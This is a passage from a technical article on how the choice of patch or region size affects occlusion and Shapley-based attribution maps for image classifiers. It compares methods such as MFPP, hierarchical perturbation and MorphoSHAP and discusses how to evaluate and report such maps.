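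A user also doesn't need to know exactly which size is best if the map shows the same pattern at several sizes, as it did for the face in the study by John and colleagues. This doesn't apply if the maps match only because they are blank.

The table lists the facts that bear on the choice, with a way to obtain each one and the mistake that its absence invites.

| Fact | How to obtain it | Error without it |
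|---|---|---|
| Object or lesion sizes and their spread | Annotated boxes, outlines or clinical measurements | One patch size leaves large objects blank and buries small ones in their surroundings |
| Whether the evidence is a part, the context or a repeated cue | No direct source; only tests at several sizes and in combination | The user takes the size of the object for the size of the evidence |
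| Whether the evidence has visible edges | Draw the segmentation over a sample of pictures | One region mixes support with counter-evidence |
| Resolution, slice spacing and resizing | Image metadata and the preparation code | The same number of pixels covers 25 metres in one dataset and 500 in another |
| The software's default region | Documentation or source code of the installed version | A programmer's guess determines the map |
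| Receptive field and token grid | Published architecture | The test removes more than the user intended, or the user takes the receptive field for the size of the evidence |
| Tolerance of missing patches | Training recipe; hide irrelevant areas and check the predicted class | Damage from the filler looks like importance |
| Saturation | Lead of the winning raw score | A blank map looks like proof that the region is irrelevant |
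| Calibration at each hidden share | Labelled pictures, masked by different amounts | Errors in confidence look like differences between region sizes |

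## Ways of choosing the region, and how to test the choice

A user who knows only roughly how large the evidence is can run several region sizes instead of betting on one. The cost depends more on the stride than on the patch. For one 224-pixel picture, leaving out the single run on the unaltered picture, the network runs this many times:

| Patch width | Stride 4 | Stride 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 2,809 | 729 |
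| 64 pixels | 1,681 | 441 |

Doubling the stride cuts the number of model runs by about 74%, while making the patch four times as wide cuts it by only about 40%. In their comparison with RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used a patch 64 pixels wide and a stride of 8 pixels, so the sliding patch took 441 runs per picture and RISE took 4,000 or 8,000.

A wide patch can move in longer steps because its map is blurred anyway. If every patch moves by half its own width, a patch of 8 pixels needs 3,025 runs of the network, and patches of 16, 32 and 64 pixels need 729, 169 and 36. All four together need 3,959 runs, only 31% more than the smallest size alone. Learned masks don't offer this saving, since six areas at 1,600 optimization steps each take 9,600 steps, and each step includes a backward pass through the network.

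### Showing every size

The simplest use of such a sweep is to print all the maps side by side on a common colour scale. The common scale is needed because plotting software often stretches each map to the full range of colours, which makes a map whose largest drop is 0.02 look as strong as one whose largest drop is 0.70.

A version that needs fewer runs tests only one place. The user centres patches of increasing width on the same point, with one run per size, and plots the drop in the raw score against the width. If the evidence adds up evenly over a large object, the drop grows with the patch's area, for instance from 0.1 at 16 pixels to 0.4 at 32 and 1.6 at 64. A small decisive cue produces nearly the full drop at 16 pixels and little more at larger widths. If the evidence is redundant, the drop stays near zero until the patch covers enough of the copies, then jumps.

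The filler also does more damage as the patch grows, which can produce a curve like any of these. A second series of patches, centred on a part of the picture that the user has good reason to think is irrelevant, gives a rough control. If both curves jump at 64 pixels, the user learns little about the evidence from the jump. The user still has to interpret the curves and decide which sizes to include.

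### Averaging over sizes

Many users want one map. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *MFPP*, combine several segmentations into one (the name stands for Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid). Their method follows these steps:

1. SLIC divides the picture five times, into 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 fragments.
2. For each division, the program blacks out random sets of fragments and runs the network on each result.
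3. Each pixel receives the average score of the masked pictures, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each, as in RISE.

The full version uses 20,000 masks and the fast version 4,000. The printed formula bases the number of masks at each scale on the number of fragments, but that would give 1,550 in total, so it isn't clear how the software divides the masks among the scales.

The formula also pools the five scales without adjusting their scores. For a model that sums the contributions of its pixels, a fragment's score differs from the average score in proportion to the total contribution of the pixels inside it. A fragment covers about 1,000 pixels at the coarsest scale and about 63 at the finest. Where contributions are even, the coarsest fragments' scores therefore differ from the average score by 16 times as much as the finest fragments' scores do, and the coarse fragments dominate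 the pooled average unless the finer scales have many more masks.

Sliding patches have the same problem, so their scores need normalising before anyone averages them. The usual ways of normalising can disagree about which place matters more. Take two places in a picture. At A, hiding 16 pixels lowers the probability by 0.02 and hiding 64 pixels lowers it by 0.10. At B, the small patch has no effect and the large one lowers the probability by 0.70. If 0.02 and 0.70 are the largest scores on their maps, the averages are:

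| Adjustment before averaging | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Divide by patch area (drop per 1,000 pixels) | 0.051 | 0.085 |
| Divide by the largest score on the map | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Dividing each map by its largest score ranks A above B, although no test at A lowered the probability by more than 0.10, because it gives a nearly blank map the same weight as a map with large drops. Dividing by area avoids this problem in this example, but it assumes that effects grow in proportion to area, which is wrong for redundant evidence.

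Every version of the average also loses the most informative fact about B, that only the large patch had an effect. A place with a moderate drop at both sizes could have the same value as B.

Yang and colleagues found that adding scales at first improved accuracy in the pointing game and then reduced it. Very small or very large fragments also lowered accuracy, so averaging over scales still requires choosing a range of sizes. They tested this on the same PASCAL photographs they used in their main comparison with other methods, so the five scales may suit those better than new photographs.

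### Searching from coarse to fine

A search can use most of its model runs on areas where hiding a large region has already had an effect. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) describes one such method, hierarchical perturbation, which hides large regions first, divides those whose scores exceed a threshold, and tests the smaller pieces in the same way. The threshold is the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores on the current map. The smallest regions are 4 by 4 pixels and overlap by half, and the filler is the average of the surrounding pixels. The paper reports better maps than RISE from far fewer masks.

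A simplified version without overlap shows how the search can reduce the number of runs. It starts with 16 tiles, each 56 pixels wide, and cuts every surviving tile into four until the tiles are 7 pixels wide. If four tiles survive each round, every round needs 16 runs, and the four rounds need 64. Testing all the 7-pixel tiles directly takes 1,024. If the evidence fills the picture and every tile survives, the search takes 1,360 runs, more than testing the 7-pixel tiles directly.

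The search assumes that an important detail affects the score of the large region around it. But support and counter-evidence can cancel inside one coarse tile, and the program then never subdivides that tile. The relative threshold can also exclude real evidence. If one tile lowers the score by 0.8, another by 0.3 and the rest by nothing, the threshold is 0.4, so the tile with the 0.3 drop isn't subdivided.

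Redundancy causes trouble later in the search, when the tiles are small. A tile that hides a whole tennis ball may produce a large drop while none of its quarters produces any. The size at which the effect vanishes is useful to know, but a final map that merges all the rounds doesn't show it.

### Testing combinations of regions

Shapley values and RISE hide many regions at once, so they can detect evidence that is repeated across several regions. They still require a choice of region, because each score belongs to a unit that someone defined beforehand.

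If a network recognises a dog whenever at least two of its ear, eye and nose are visible, and each is a separate region, then each region has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the segmentation algorithm merges the ear and the eye, the merged region is enough by itself and the nose never affects the result, so their values become 1 and 0. The nose's value drops to 0 because of the merge, even though the network and the photograph are unchanged.

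Limited computing time pushes users towards large regions. An exact Shapley calculation needs 1,024 model runs for 10 regions and about 33.6 million for 25, so programs sample combinations of regions instead. Even with sampling, Blücher and colleagues used only 25 superpixels when they compared explanation methods, to make sure that the Shapley values had converged. Computing time, rather than anything known about the evidence, therefore determined the size of each superpixel, which is about 45 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture.

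### Regions from segmentation models

Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model from 2023, outlines whole objects and their parts. (It is unrelated to the study by Bansal and colleagues, which is also abbreviated SAM.) Using the model's outlines as regions assumes that the network being explained relies on objects and their parts. The assumption fails if that network relies on the texture of a forest or the sea around a ship.

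Segmented regions can overlap. *LCE* (2024), a method for explaining diagnoses from ultrasound images, computes Shapley values for segmented regions and discards the smaller of any two that overlap by more than 90%. Two regions that overlap by 85% both remain. If either one is enough for the diagnosis, the Shapley calculation divides the credit equally between them, so each appears half as important as it would without the other.

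The same work found that a black filler patch on an ultrasound image looks much like a benign tumour, and that the network assigned a completely black image a 96% probability of being benign. Blackening an accurately outlined lesion may therefore replace it with what looks like a benign tumour.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) takes its regions from brightness instead of a trained segmentation model. It thresholds the image at many grey levels, treats each connected bright or dark area as a shape, and fills the shape's holes. The shapes nest inside one another, so the method covers many sizes. It estimates a Shapley value for each shape, using grey as the replacement value, and labels the shape by its relative area and its geometry, such as "circle" or "elongated".

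Nesting shrinks the Shapley values of inner shapes. A pixel stays visible if any shape that contains it is present, so adding a small shape changes nothing while a larger shape around it is visible. When shapes are added in random order, a shape inside three larger ones comes before all of them only a quarter of the time, so its own Shapley value is correspondingly small. The heatmap partly makes up for this by giving each pixel the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it.

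Prabhakaran and colleagues averaged deletion and insertion scores over three networks. The table compares their shapes with 50 SLIC superpixels and with ShapBPT, a method that merges neighbouring regions into a tree. Each cell gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

| Dataset | MorphoSHAP | SLIC superpixels | ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.126 / 0.876 | 0.223 / 0.736 | 0.175 / 0.792 |
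| EuroSAT satellite images | 0.116 / 0.885 | 0.364 / 0.616 | 0.330 / 0.633 |
| Galaxy10 telescope images | 0.116 / 0.876 | 0.138 / 0.776 | 0.074 / 0.811 |

The shapes did best on five of these six scores, and MorphoSHAP was also faster, taking 0.13 seconds per ImageNet photograph compared with 0.82 for the superpixels. But the shapes differ from the superpixels in number, nesting and outline all at once, and the comparison tested only one number of superpixels. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to do worse when a network relies on fine texture.

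### How the network copes with the altered pictures

None of these strategies helps if the network's response to the altered pictures depends little on what remains visible. Blücher and colleagues measure this with the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. They hide superpixels in random order, record the probability of the originally predicted class after each step, and average over the steps and over many orders. This average is the random baseline $B$ that cancels out of SRG. A high value means that the network still recognises the class from the superpixels that remain.

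They track the original class because the highest probability across all classes can be misleading. A network may assign a very high probability to "checkerboard" when shown a half-hidden dog, or to "duck" if the filler came from a photograph of a duck.

When one part of the set-up was varied at a time, the typical spread in R-OMS was 0.188 for the filler, 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels. The best superpixel size depended on the filler. Large superpixels gave higher values with plain colours or content from another photograph, while the two inpainting methods did better with small ones, since small gaps are easier to fill convincingly.

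Segment Anything's regions raised R-OMS for the simple fillers and lowered it for the inpainting methods. Blücher and colleagues conclude that these regions are generally not worth the extra computation for making occlusion more reliable. The model's training also mattered, since a ResNet-50 trained with a more elaborate recipe recognised heavily occluded pictures that the standard ResNet-50 could not.

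However, R-OMS is a poor target for choosing a region, because a high value is reassuring only if the region's content is really gone. A filler that restored the original pixels would get the highest possible value while hiding nothing. The gain from Segment Anything's outlines may also come partly from incomplete hiding, because a region's silhouette can reveal the object that was there.

### Forty ways to rank the same methods

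Blücher and colleagues ranked explanation methods in 40 set-ups, which combined four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), five fillers and two versions of ResNet-50. They used 100 ImageNet photographs. The methods were mostly gradient-based, with a random map for comparison.

The rankings can conflict badly. In one example, with random training images as filler, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods when the most influential pixels were removed first, and last when the least influential were removed first. With a diffusion model as filler, both results reversed. Someone could therefore promote a particular method by choosing a set-up that favours it.

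They then measured how closely each ranking agreed with the most common one, counting errors near the top more heavily, and correlated this agreement with the features of the set-up:

| Feature of the set-up | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of superpixels | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Filler | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Network | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| R-OMS | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Region size thus did as much as the filler to determine which method performed best, although the filler had a much larger effect on R-OMS itself. The table even overstates the filler's effect, because fillers have no natural order, and Blücher and colleagues tried every order and kept the highest correlation.

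At low R-OMS, the random map beat established methods in both removal orders. As R-OMS rose, the curves for different methods moved further apart when the most influential pixels were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together when the least influential were removed first (−0.92), which is why combining the two orders helps. The 7 rankings that remained under SRG differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network's layers, the standard deviation across the 40 set-ups fell from about 0.11 to about 0.02.

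SRG therefore largely fixes comparisons between methods that score single pixels, which were the only methods in the 40 set-ups. The experiment did not compare occlusion maps made with different region sizes, so it doesn't show that SRG can pick the right size.

A small example shows why it may not. Suppose a score of 1 is made up of 0.6 that either of two neighbouring cues, A or B, can supply alone, and 0.4 from a separate cue C. Hiding one cue at a time lowers the score by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. Hiding A and B together lowers it by 0.6, so a map from larger regions ranks them above C. The table lists two test results for each map, the area with the most important region removed first (lower is better) and then SRG (higher is better). Both tests average the score over the start and every removal step.

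| What the test removes at each step | Map from small regions | Map from large regions |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.60 / −0.05 |
| A and B together, or C | 0.53 / −0.07 | 0.47 / 0.07 |

Each test favours the map made with regions the same size as those the test removes. The ranking of the maps reverses under SRG as it does under the simpler score, because SRG cancels the baseline but not the effect of the removal step.

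Blücher and colleagues measured the advantage of using the same filler for the maps and the test. Shapley maps lost up to 0.072 of SRG when their filler differed from the test's, but at most 0.015 when the test used only the order that removes the most influential superpixels first. Even with a different filler, Shapley maps beat the other methods in the comparison. Both the maps and the test used 25 superpixels, so the results don't show how much of this lead would remain if the test used regions of another size.

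### Choosing the size with the best score

Picking the region size that scores best favours whatever the score rewards. A localisation score rewards regions that fit the annotated object. If a network recognises ships by the water, a wide patch that correctly marks the water scores lower than a narrow one whose highest point happens to fall on the ship. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, warn that an explanation's fidelity to the model and its plausibility to people need not go together. When a heatmap looks wrong, the viewer can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

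Asking people which map they prefer has a similar weakness. In a study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, 43 participants chose the MorphoSHAP map as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials. MorphoSHAP's shapes follow visible outlines, so they would probably look clear even if the network ignored those outlines.

Deletion tests need no annotations, but they may give a map a high score just because deleting its pixels damages the picture. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show pictures in which deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels changed the prediction although most of the content was still visible. On each of the four networks they tested, deletion often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones. On the convolutional networks, the deletion, blurring and averaging tests all ranked SmoothGrad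 first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that its scattered maps spread the damage over the whole picture.

Small patches also tend to give more scattered maps than large ones, so a deletion test may favour small patches for the same reason. This would fit the results of Bansal and colleagues, where large patches did worse on deletion and better on insertion.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues replace the most important parts of the picture with inpainted content from the second most probable class and check whether the network now predicts that class. This excludes changes in the prediction to unrelated classes, and it ranked Grad-CAM or a similar method first. But the inpainting model works poorly on scattered single pixels, so they average every map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels before inpainting. The test therefore sets its own region size, and it works only for classes that the inpainting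 model can generate.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, keep the simple fillers and correct the scores. They multiply each prediction by a weight that is 1 if the altered picture resembles some class as closely as the original does, and 0 if the resemblance is no closer than a plain grey image's. They apply this weight to RISE, occlusion and LIME, and to the score used to evaluate the maps. But a patch that hides the whole object lowers the resemblance even if the filler does no harm, so the correction depends on the size of the patch.

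Averaging over a dataset can also hide differences between patch sizes on individual images. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, half have small objects and half have large ones. A 16-pixel patch locates all 50 small objects and 15 of the large ones, and a 64-pixel patch does the reverse. Both sizes score 65%, although only one of them succeeds on 70 of the photographs. The same thing can happen less neatly in real data. In the patch experiments by Bansal and colleagues, averages were stable but results for single images were not. Reporting how often each size does better, and on which kinds of image, would reveal these differences.

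Choosing the best size separately for each photograph creates another problem, because the highest score is partly luck. If eight sizes are equally good and each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.057 on average, which is nearly as large as RISE's lead of 0.065 over a sliding patch. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the size on some photographs and reporting its score on others, preferably with a different removal step and filler.

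### One best region, or a question for each region

Researchers who propose new kinds of region usually assume, with good reason, that some regions explain a network better than others. If a network responds to a whole wheel, a region that fits the wheel gives a single number for that cue, while the number for a region that covers half the wheel depends on what happens to the other half. Pihlgren and Främling concluded that segmentation and smoothing affect the quality of an explanation more than the choice of perturbation method does, which would be surprising if all regions were equally good. And a doctor who receives six maps with no advice has to choose between them, although the developer was better placed to do so.

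Sarpong and Commey treat the region as part of the question instead. They say that pixel scores and superpixel scores are not directly comparable, and that asking which of two methods is correct is usually "ill-posed". The interaction formula for occlusion supports this view, because the drops for a 16-pixel and a 64-pixel patch are sums of different sets of interaction terms, so they can differ even when both are exact. Prabhakaran and colleagues also write that changing the units changes the explanation, although they then rank different units by insertion and deletion.

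Even if each region is treated as a separate question, a map can still be a bad answer. This happens when the edges of a black square cause the drop in score, whatever the square's size, or when a RISE map is made from too few masks. Some questions are also of no use to the person asking, and few people want to know what happens when a single pixel disappears.

The disagreement is about whether any test can rank regions without relying on its own choice of region. Deletion, insertion and SRG can't in the example with cues A, B and C. Synthetic pictures with removable parts, such as those by Hesse and colleagues, allow a more independent test, because the experimenter can measure the effect of each part and compare it with the map. Someone still has to define the parts, but they don't come from the explanation method.

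A practical purpose can also determine the choice of region. If engineers want to know whether a network would still detect a pedestrian behind a lamp post, the region should have the width and shape of a lamp post.

### Reporting the choice

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution maps. Its second item covers the region directly. It asks what counts as a feature, how the study groups features, and whether the software smooths, clips or rescales the scores before displaying them. Their two worked examples concern a credit-risk model and integrated gradients, not occlusion. For a sliding patch, the entries might look like this:

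| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | ResNet-50, raw score for "dog" |
| R2. Features, grouping and display | Squares of 32 pixels, score at the centre, bilinear enlargement, signed values |
| R3. Reference | Average colour of the training images |
| R4. Value function or perturbations | One square hidden at a time, the rest of the picture intact |
| R5. Path, combinations or sampling | All 625 positions at a stride of 8 |
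| R6. Mathematical guarantees | The scores need not add up to the prediction |
| R7. Approximation and randomness | Fixed filler, no random sampling |
| R8. Sanity check | Change in the map after randomising the network's weights |
| R9. Fidelity and stability | SRG, with the test's own regions and filler; similarity to maps from 24 and 40 pixels |
| R10. Known failures | Redundant evidence can leave the map blank; the filler can add edges |

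They also give a procedure for maps that disagree. The researcher first checks that both maps explain the same output with the same size of feature. Two occlusion maps with different patch sizes fail this check. The researcher then compares the fillers and the meaning of a missing feature, and finally estimates each map's error by running it with a larger budget. The researcher should report that the methods really disagree only if all of these match.

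Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. None of its ten items covers how researchers chose the region, which matters for occlusion. Someone who tried eight patch sizes and printed the most attractive map could complete every item truthfully. Researchers could close this gap by also reporting which sizes they tried, what rule they used to choose among them, and which pictures they used to make the choice.
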